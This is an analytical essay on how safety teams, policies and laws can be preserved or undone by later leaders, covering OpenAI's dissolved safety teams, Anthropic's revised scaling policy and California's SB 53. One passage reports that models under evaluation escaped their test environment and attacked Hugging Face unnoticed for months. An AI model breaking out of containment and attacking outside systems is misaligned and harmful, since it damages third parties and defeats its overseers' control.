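# Designing safety functions that survive hostile future leadership

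## What a safety function is and how a successor can undo it

A safety function is a team, office, board or rule that is meant to detect danger in an organisation's work and can slow or stop that work in response. At an AI company, it may be a team that tests each new model and can hold back its release. At a hospital, it may be a committee that must approve a trial before researchers can enrol patients. It can also be a written rule that needs no staff, such as one that halts a production line when a gas reading passes a fixed level.

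Leaders who want a safety function, or at least accept one, use the ordinary powers of their office to set it up. They hire people, assign money and write rules. Their successors inherit the same powers and can use them to take the safeguard apart. De Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001) quotes Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, on this problem in government agencies. Moe's point is that a group in power can design whatever structure it likes, "but it does not own what it creates", and whoever holds authority tomorrow becomes the new owner.

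Hostile leadership means leaders who want a given safeguard weakened or removed, whatever their reasons. A hostile leader may be reckless, but may also be right that the safeguard is slow or that it guards against a danger that has passed. A safeguard that stops a reckless leader from removing it also stops a sensible one, which strengthens the objection that the past should not bind the future. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a constitution two centuries old should have such power over people now.

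### Three grades of survival

A safeguard can survive a hostile leader in one sense but not another. Formal survival means that it still exists on paper. Working survival means that it still has its staff, money, powers and access to information. Effective survival means that it still changes the leader's decisions.

Suppose an AI company's policy requires a five-member review board to examine every model before release. A new chief executive leaves the policy alone, but when three members' terms end, nobody fills their seats. The board's four analysts move to the product division, and the board now receives each model's test results the evening before launch. The board still meets and the annual report still lists it, so it has survived formally. But it has lost its working survival, and because every model ships on the date the chief executive picked, it has lost its effective survival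 too. This is called hollowing out, which means leaving a safeguard formally in place while removing its staff, money, access or members.

An office can also keep all its analysts and funding while the leader reads its reports and carries on as planned, so working survival does not guarantee effective survival. Effective survival is also the hardest to observe, because it requires comparing what leaders decided with what they would have decided without the office. A board that has blocked nothing for five years may be powerless, or managers may have stopped bringing it plans they expect it to block.

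### Ways to undo a safeguard

A successor can undo a safeguard in at least nine ways. The government examples below date from the first weeks of the second Trump administration. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, by the law professors Freeman and Jacobs (2025), describes that period.

- Abolish it, as the administration set out to do with the US Agency for International Development.
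- Dismiss or replace its members: the president fired 17 inspectors general, officials who audit and investigate their own agencies and report to the agency's head and to Congress.
- Leave seats vacant, so that a board lacks the quorum it needs to act; dismissals did this to the National Labor Relations Board.
- Cut its money or staff: the reported plan for the aid agency kept about 290 of 10,000 employees.
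- Withhold information, so that reviewers see a plan late, in part or never.
- Rewrite the rule, through whatever procedure produced it.
- Reinterpret the rule, keeping the text and adopting a reading under which it covers less.
- Move the risky activity outside its scope, to a subsidiary, a contractor or a project with another label.
- Let it expire, where a sunset clause ends the safeguard on a set date unless someone renews it.

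Some of these methods are much more visible than others. *Structural Deregulation* (2021), an earlier article by Freeman and Jacobs, distinguishes repealing particular rules from attacking an agency's capacity, such as by understaffing it, sidelining its experts or loading it with busywork. Repeal usually requires a public procedure that a court can review, and the next administration can reverse it fairly easily. Attacks on capacity happen largely out of view, US law offers few remedies for them, and a later administration that wants the agency back must spend time rebuilding it. The article is about presidents and criticizes what they had done, but the distinction also applies to companies, where a chief executive often has more control over staff and budgets than a president does. If a design makes only abolition difficult, a hostile leader will tend to use the less visible methods instead.

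### Binding oneself and binding others

The oldest idea behind durable safeguards is precommitment, or self-binding, in which a person removes an option now to avoid misusing it later. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional account, in which a person decides calmly to prevent later decisions made in passion. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them.

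*Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes Spinoza applying the story to politics. Spinoza treated a state's fundamental laws as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse a later order against those laws are still obeying the king. Ulysses commanded the ship and could order his own release, so the restraint depended on the crew refusing that order.

Elster had earlier described constitutions as self-binding of this sort, but later largely gave up that view. In the preface to the same book, Elster credits the change to a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors set out to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster calls the remark too stark but closer to the truth than the older view. Seip's remark fits safety functions well. Although a founder who expects to stay may be restraining a future self, one who designs against a successor is restraining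 someone else, who never asked for the restraint and has no reason to be grateful for it.

### Commitments that a ruler cannot break alone

The theory of credible commitment deals with this harder problem of holding a powerful person to a promise they would now prefer to escape. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect that the person who made it will keep it even when tempted to break it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, developed the idea using the case of the English Crown. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown did not repay the principal until 1628.

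A ruler can make promises credible by building a record of keeping them, or by accepting constraints that make those promises impossible to break. North and Weingast found that the record alone was very seldom enough. A king at war who might lose his throne cared far more about the money within reach than about the loans he might want in ten years.

After the revolution of 1688, Parliament relied on constraints on the Crown, which now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan or raise taxes. The Crown could no longer legislate alone or dismiss judges who displeased it, and Parliament could audit its spending. Such rules can still fail if nobody has a motive to uphold them. North and Weingast point to two motives. The Crown's opponents had already dethroned two kings, so the threat of removal was credible. Parliament also agreed to supply enough tax revenue, which paid for King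 William's war against France and removed the main temptation to cheat lenders. The settlement was self-enforcing in the sense that the major parties had reasons to keep to it after they had made it. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade.

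Scholars dispute how much of this the revolution explains. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarises critics who hold that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterwards. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, grants that several veto points (places where someone can block a decision) can make a government's promises more credible, but argues that this depends on the structure of partisan interests. Similarly, a rule that the chief executive needs a second signature to change a safety policy protects the policy only if the second signatory has some reason to refuse.

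### When groups insulate what they build

Moe argues that a group that expects to lose power has a motive to insulate its agency from whoever comes next. According to de Figueiredo's summary of Moe, the group writes a detailed mandate that leaves later managers little discretion, fills the agency with professionals who will defend their autonomy, limits political oversight, places the agency in a friendly part of the government, and enlarges the role of the courts. These measures restrain the founders as well as their opponents, and they make the agency worse at its job.

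Moe (2005), in *Power and Political Institutions*, criticizes scholars in Weingast's tradition for tending to explain institutions by the gains they bring to everyone involved. In politics, the winners can impose an institution on losers who have no practical way to leave. A later leader who attacks a safeguard may have been one of those losers, and if so, an appeal to mutual benefit will do little to persuade them.

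De Figueiredo turned Moe's argument into two games. In the simpler game, one of two groups gains power at random in each period. The group in power runs its own programme and either dismantles the rival's or spares it. A programme that runs alone is worth 1 to its owner; if both run, each owner gets a smaller amount, β. A group holds power in any period with probability γ, and it values each period at a fraction δ of the one before. Suppose each group spares the other's programme until the other group first dismantles something, and from then on dismantles at every chance. Sparing the rival yields β in every period. Dismantling yields 1 now and 1 in each later period in power, but nothing in the other periods. Sparing is therefore worthwhile if β is at least 1 − δ + δγ. If δ is 0.9 and a group has an even chance of holding power, β must be at least 0.55. For a group that holds power nine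 periods in ten, β must be at least 0.91, so restraint breaks down most easily when one group is much more likely to hold power than the other.

In the other game, a group may permanently insulate its programme the first time it holds power, but the programme then keeps only a fraction α of its value. If a group's rival has already insulated its own programme, the group gets αβ in every period by insulating. If it does not insulate, it gets β now and in later periods when it holds power, and nothing in other periods. As before, insulating is worthwhile if α is at least 1 − δ + δγ. With δ again at 0.9, a group that expects to hold power one period in ten will accept insulation that preserves only 19 per cent of the programme's value. A group with even odds will require at least 55 per cent, and one that expects power nine periods in ten will require at least 91 per cent.

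The theory therefore predicts that it is mainly weak groups in a rare spell of power that will insulate their programmes, provided the lock will hold and would not damage the programme too much. It does not predict insulation by a group confident of staying in power. Moe treated uncertainty as the driving force behind insulation. De Figueiredo finds that as two groups' chances of holding power become more equal, the range of conditions under which both insulate widens, but so does the range under which neither does. Evenly matched rivals who value continuity may leave each other's work alone without any locks.

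The theory also gives little reason to insulate an agency by statute in a parliamentary system, because the next majority can repeal the protection along with the agency. A company whose chief executive can rewrite every internal policy is in a similar position. In the United States, a bill must get past several veto points, which makes a law hard to enact and then hard to repeal. However, American courts can strike down statutory protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court on June 29, 2026, struck down the rule that limited the grounds on which a president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission.

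Some evidence supports the insurance motive. *Competing for transparency* (2015) compared 31 Mexican states and the Federal District and found that the more politically competitive states passed access-to-information laws sooner. The timing best fit the explanation that incumbents wanted a way to monitor the government in case they lost power. *Strategic Delegation?* notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure both electoral uncertainty and insulation, so the finding doesn't settle the theory. If the theory is right, a founder who is confident of running a company for twenty years will see little reason to protect its safety function from a successor, which leaves the function exposed if the founder loses control sooner.

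### What counts as a test

In de Figueiredo's game, insulation works by assumption. Only cases can show which real devices come close to that, and many cases are uninformative. A safeguard that no one has opposed is untested, however old it is, so survival statistics are weaker evidence of durability than they look. A case tests a safeguard only if a leader wanted it gone and had the means to act, whether or not the leader succeeded.

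The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that supervises lenders, has met these conditions more than once. *Administrative Sabotage* recounts that Mick Mulvaney had sponsored legislation to abolish the bureau before President Trump put him in charge of it in 2017. Mulvaney then declined to request money for its operations. The bureau outlasted him, at least formally. Freeman and Jacobs report that in February 2025 its new head, Russell Vought, closed the headquarters and ordered all work to stop. Checking only whether the bureau still existed would have missed most of what either leader did to it, so the outcome of a test needs to be graded as formal, working or effective survival.

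The reason for an outcome also matters. If a leader fails because a court reinstates the dismissed members, that is evidence about removal protection, but a failure caused by an election or a merger provides very little evidence about the safeguard's design. The hardest cases to score are those in which a leader considered an attack, judged the drawbacks too great and left no record, because from outside they look the same as cases in which nobody ever opposed the safeguard.

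## What happened to safety teams inside AI companies

The most common safeguard at an AI company is an ordinary internal team. Management creates it, picks its head, sets its budget and can move its members to other work, usually without telling anyone outside the company. No contract, charter or law prevents this. Such a team is cheap and quick to set up, so a more elaborate design is justified only if it lasts longer or works better than an ordinary team would under leaders who have lost interest in it.

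OpenAI's safety teams are the best documented, because the company announced several of them publicly and journalists followed what happened to them. Three of the four described here did research or gave advice and had no known power to hold back a release. Only Preparedness, which assessed whether models were dangerous, comes close to being a full safety function. The other three still help show how long management's goodwill toward such teams lasts.

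### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing capacity, which in AI research mostly means time on specialised chips.

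OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to that share, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more between reviews. Executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a lack of computing power had kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

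It is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible readings. If the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, the promise could have meant 20 units every year, in which case the team should have had about 17 by the time it closed. If it meant 5 units a year for four years, the team should have had about 4. If it meant 1 unit a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, the team was due less than 1 unit, and nobody could have proved a breach before 2027. It was also unclear who would receive the compute. In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but also said it expected many other teams to contribute.

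Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments over its compute allocation. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, management could withhold compute from the team through routine budgeting, without announcing a change of policy.

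Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. People who care about safety can reasonably disagree about that choice, so the closure alone does not show that management had stopped caring. But a change of strategy in May does little to explain why executives had been refusing requests for compute while the original promise still stood.

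Most of this account rests on anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was correcting its paperwork. But while such terms are in force, the people best placed to report that a safety team is being weakened have a strong financial reason not to.

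### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Other safety staff were leaving at the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that roughly 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks, and that only about 16 remained. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. The figures are a former employee's estimate, but his account suggests that a safety team can shrink without anyone in charge deciding to shrink it.

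Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, the OpenAI team that advised on how prepared the company and the wider world were for AGI. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic research went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that other staff dispersed. Brundage said that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. One colleague left soon afterwards, citing both Brundage's departure and the end of the team.

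According to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*, some of the AGI Readiness team's projects were to pass to Mission Alignment, a group that Altman had announced a month earlier. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had disbanded that group too, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A spokesperson said that the staff would do similar work in their new roles (Çıtak, 2026). Achiam resigned that July, according to Gizmodo. A project that began in AGI Readiness could therefore have lost its team twice in about sixteen months, even though each transfer would have looked sensible.

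The job of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was to communicate the company's mission to the public and to its own employees, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Ftrain. Closing the team removed an internal advocate but probably had little direct effect on model testing. Gizmodo's description of the team as apparently the successor to Superalignment therefore overstates what OpenAI lost.

### The dispute over Preparedness

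Preparedness had more influence on what OpenAI released. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, says the team was formed in December 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its leadership changed often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then stepped down in early 2025 to work on healthcare applications. Candela presented the move as his own choice to return to hands-on work after years in management.

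By April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work. A Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff whose leadership rotates every year, now governed it. In February 2026, the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. In July, it placed its safety and research teams under a single executive, Mia Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second such merger in under two years. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement.

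In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as the team's head. The Next Web added the denial to its story, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

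The two accounts agree that different people now lead different areas of risk and that Scandinaro no longer runs the whole. The Next Web concluded that no single team now had the full picture, while on OpenAI's account Jain has it, one level further up. Their most important disagreement is over who can overrule the specialists. If the specialists answer to the head of safety, OpenAI has removed a layer of management, but if in practice they answer to the managers of the teams that build the models, Preparedness survives only formally. Organisation charts from before and after July, showing who sets each specialist's budget and reviews their work, would largely settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published them.

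The evidence from around the time of the change is mixed. Weeks before it, OpenAI learned that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The breakout had gone unnoticed for months, even though OpenAI had a head of Preparedness. In early August, after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached a level that company policy classed as critical, so the safeguard, whatever form it then took, still affected a major decision.

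| OpenAI team | Stated task or promise | Lifespan | Staff | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Solve control of superintelligent AI in four years, with 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | 10 months | About 25 reassigned; both leaders left | Folded into general research |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on readiness for AGI | Start unclear; closed October 2024 | Dispersed; leader left | Economic research to the chief economist; some projects to Mission Alignment |
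| Mission Alignment | Promote the company's mission | About 16 months | Seven moved; leader became chief futurist, then resigned | Similar work in new roles, according to OpenAI |
| Preparedness | Track and reduce catastrophic risks | 31 months to July 2026; OpenAI says it continues | No reported job losses; head moved to other research | Separate leads for each area of risk |

### Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

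Other technology companies had closed similar teams earlier. Microsoft's ethics and society group helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere, leaving about seven, and Microsoft cut the rest in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The company kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the principles and rules. In this case, working alongside product teams did not protect safety staff.

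Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to its generative AI products division and others to AI infrastructure. The company said they would continue to support responsible development. Neither Microsoft nor Meta had changed its chief executive.

Twitter's case is closer to the usual picture of a hostile successor. Its machine-learning ethics team had published unflattering findings about the company's systems, including evidence that its timeline algorithm amplified some political content more than other content. Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, and about a week later mass layoffs eliminated the team. The layoffs removed roughly half of all staff, so they do not show that Musk singled the team out, but the team's record of candid publication did not protect it under the new owner.

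### How the teams came apart

OpenAI mostly ended these teams by moving people to other work. The obvious protection for a safety team, a rule against firing its head, would have done little here because Leike and Brundage resigned, and Mądry and Scandinaro took other research jobs inside the company. A manager who wants to remove a safety lead can offer them an interesting post elsewhere, and outsiders will find it hard to tell that offer from an ordinary promotion.

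Executives refused Superalignment resources, then its best-connected leader lost his influence, and then the remaining leader resigned in frustration. By that point, merging the team with others could look like routine reorganization. AGI Readiness closed when its leader resigned. Both teams depended heavily on one or two people whose standing won them money and attention, and neither continued after those people left.

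Altman was chief executive when OpenAI created all four teams and when it closed or reorganised them, and he had announced Mission Alignment himself. The problem described earlier, of a founder trying to restrain an unwilling successor, is therefore only part of the danger, because the person who made a promise may also break it when circumstances change. OpenAI had turned increasingly towards products, and by 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public while Altman told staff to drop "side quests". Like the lenders to James I, the members of Superalignment had a promise from someone who could change its terms and whom they could not force to keep it.

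We can't estimate from these cases how often safety teams close, because journalists write about the teams that do and rarely about those that carry on for years. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a report from the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company, summarises testimony by Zico Kolter, the OpenAI director who chairs the board's safety committee. Kolter listed groups working on safeguards and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, the rules for model behaviour, and investigations, and said that other teams were doing some of the research previously done by the two teams that closed in 2024. OpenAI clearly did not abandon safety work, but the record supports the narrower claim that a particular team, with its own leader, budget and agenda, can disappear within a year or two of its launch even when the chief executive who approved it stays.

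### Whether safety staff work better inside other teams

Companies that break up a central safety team usually say that safety work belongs close to the people building the product. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it could set the two sides against each other. The Next Web wrote that a central office can become a place where people who are not closest to the models write warnings that are filed and forgotten.

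A biologist outside the team training a model might find, a month before launch, that the model gives worryingly good advice on growing a pathogen. If the biologist had worked inside that team, they might have noticed the problem three months earlier, when changing the training data was still easy. But if their manager is also responsible for the launch date, the warning may stop with that manager. A central safety team can take the objection to the chief executive, though it may hear about the problem too late to do more than ask for a delay. A company can get some of both benefits by placing specialists in product teams while a separate safety head decides their pay and hears their objections. OpenAI's description of Preparedness is compatible with that arrangement.

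The case for embedding is also weaker for some kinds of work than for others. People who test a model before release benefit a lot from early access to it. Superalignment studied systems that did not yet exist, so embedding could not bring its members closer to a launch. Moving them into general research could still have improved their ideas or spread them more widely, but it also put long-term work in direct competition with projects that would produce results sooner.

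Several kinds of evidence would separate a real improvement from decline:

- how many hours, and how much compute, the reassigned staff spend on safety a year after the move, compared with a year before it;
- how early in a model's development they first see it, and how long they have to test it;
- whether they can take an objection past the manager responsible for the launch, and how often they do;
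- how many launches change or slip because of what they find.

The public record covers little of this. There is no earlier count to compare with Kolter's figure of 200. That figure also includes people who build safeguards for current products, whereas Kokotajlo counted only those who worked on AGI safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. The company told Obsolete that its practices remained "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair. Also in April, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's updated policy on catastrophic risks but noted that it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in dangerous subjects. These changes came after OpenAI had begun spreading preparedness work across teams, but there is no evidence that doing so caused them. Competition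 to release models faster could have produced both.

The evidence leans towards Superalignment having declined, since the team was already short of compute before OpenAI merged it into other research. Whether Preparedness has declined is unclear. The slowdown in August 2026 is the best evidence that its work still influences OpenAI's decisions, but OpenAI has not said who made that one.

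## Choosing the legal form: policy, order, contract or statute

OpenAI's managers could close or rearrange its safety teams because only a management decision had created them. A founder who wants more protection can put a safeguard into a legal form that is harder for a successor to change. The table lists six forms, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last two rows describe US federal law.

| Form | Who can change it | Vote needed | Notice | Fastest change |
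|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Management, unless the policy names someone else | None | None, unless the policy requires it | Same day |
| Board resolution | The company's directors | Usually a majority at a valid meeting, or all directors in writing | Set by the bylaws; directors can waive it | Same day |
| Executive order | The president | None; one signature | None | Same day |
| Contract | All the parties together | Each party's consent | Whatever the contract requires | As soon as the parties agree |
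| Statute | Congress and the president | A majority in each house, usually 60 senators to end debate, and a signature; or two-thirds of each house to override a veto | Public bill and recorded stages | Days in an emergency; usually months or years |
| Constitution | Congress and the states | Usually two-thirds of each house, then three-quarters of the states | Public debate in many legislatures | About 100 days, for the voting-age amendment of 1971 |

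The ranking is only approximate. A contract gives little protection if the other party doesn't mind a breach, while a board resolution can be quite firm if the directors are independent of the chief executive. The stronger forms are also harder to obtain. A chief executive can publish a policy in a day, but a statute has to pass a legislature, which may change the proposal a great deal. Even a constitutional provision can be repealed, as the US ban on alcohol was less than fifteen years after the states ratified it in January 1919.

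### Policies that companies can rewrite

AI companies have put most of their safety rules into published policies. The main thing stopping a company from dropping such a policy is public embarrassment, and some companies have dropped theirs anyway.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military project to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, under the same chief executive, Sundar Pichai, Google removed the list from its principles. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on technology that supports national security. Google gave no notice, and nobody outside the company had a vote.

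Anthropic had a more demanding procedure for changing its safety policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any change. The board then approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the directors. But the company need not publish a new version before the day it takes effect. Version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause, was published and took effect on February 24, 2026.

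Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory trials did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

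These reasons are closely related to the case against binding a successor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the image Elster used for self-binding. Ulysses had a crew who would refuse his later orders, but Anthropic's directors, who had promised the public to restrain themselves, could release themselves by voting.

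The promise had also been looser than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to an exception in a footnote. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, adopted well before Anthropic dropped the pause, extended the exception to ordinary competition by letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

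Williams and Freund, who write for the AI policy institute GovAI, at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy but later warmed to it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They also accept that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise that the company will not follow in practice. But they note that a pledge to pause meant releasing an unsafe model would do more damage to the company's reputation, and that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Chris Painter, the director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also saw merit in the new public reports. But according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*,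 he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a policy without sharp limits allows one small rationalisation after another. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

The policy did some good while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on for the relevant models in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it fits the general pattern, in which the policy changed decisions while compliance was manageable and the board rewrote it before the most demanding requirements applied.

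Version 3.0 also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If a report justifies going ahead largely on the ground that rivals' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve it, which gives the Trust a veto over this type of decision. However, Anthropic only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so the board could abolish the veto without the Trust's consent. A designer can avoid this weakness by making the amendment rule at least as strict as the strictest rule it protects.

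The policy has kept changing. Anthropic lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between early April and late May 2026, which makes four versions in thirteen weeks. Frequent revision may well be sensible in a field that moves this fast, but it makes it harder for outsiders to notice a weakening among routine corrections.

### Executive orders and the AI Safety Institute

An executive order has the force of law inside the government, but a later president can revoke it simply by signing another. President Biden signed the main US order on AI safety on October 30, 2023. It required companies training the largest models to report the training and their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never put the reporting requirement into a statute.

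The US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, outlived the order, but with a narrower idea of safety and a different political purpose. The Commerce Department had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. It kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and took on more work on foreign AI systems and American competitiveness.

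Congress had not created the institute by name. Its legal basis was the department's control of NIST and NIST's general statutory duties concerning AI standards, and the renamed centre kept that basis. Revoking the order therefore did not automatically close the institute, and Lutnick could change its name and mission without a vote. A later secretary could use the same powers to shrink the centre.

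A year later, the centre still lacked firmer support. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for the government to strengthen it and make it the main federal institution for the safety of the most advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* records that in the same week of June 2026 the White House issued a new executive order on advanced AI, and two members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. A later president could revoke the new order without Congress, as with the old one, but would need Congress to undo the bill if it were enacted.

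### Agreements that need someone else's consent

A contract adds another party who can refuse to change the terms. The closest example at an AI company comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to decide whether to object, obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Another lets a committee of the nonprofit's board require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release.

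A new chief executive could not cancel these terms the way Google cancelled its weapons pledge, but might be able to reinterpret them. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", and has not published the contractual language behind the committee's approval right. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell if a later leader adopted a narrower reading. The terms also depend on the attorneys general being willing to enforce them. A successor to either office might care less about AI, or might release the company from its promises in exchange for a payment or some other concession.

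### How California made a company's own promises enforceable

A statute can set safety rules itself, or it can require companies to write and follow their own. California mainly took the second approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reproduces the definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more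 than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that only the state's attorney general can bring the case. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. The penalty alone would seldom outweigh the profit from releasing a major model a month earlier. The lawsuit could matter more than the fine, because it would put the company's internal records and reasons before a court.

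The statute protects the duty to have a framework much better than it protects the framework's content. A company may weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. For example, a framework might require an outside laboratory to test every new model. The company breaks the law if a hostile chief executive releases a model without that test, but probably not if the chief executive first deletes the requirement and explains why. The law is useful because it makes the company disclose such a change, but no one outside the company has to approve it.

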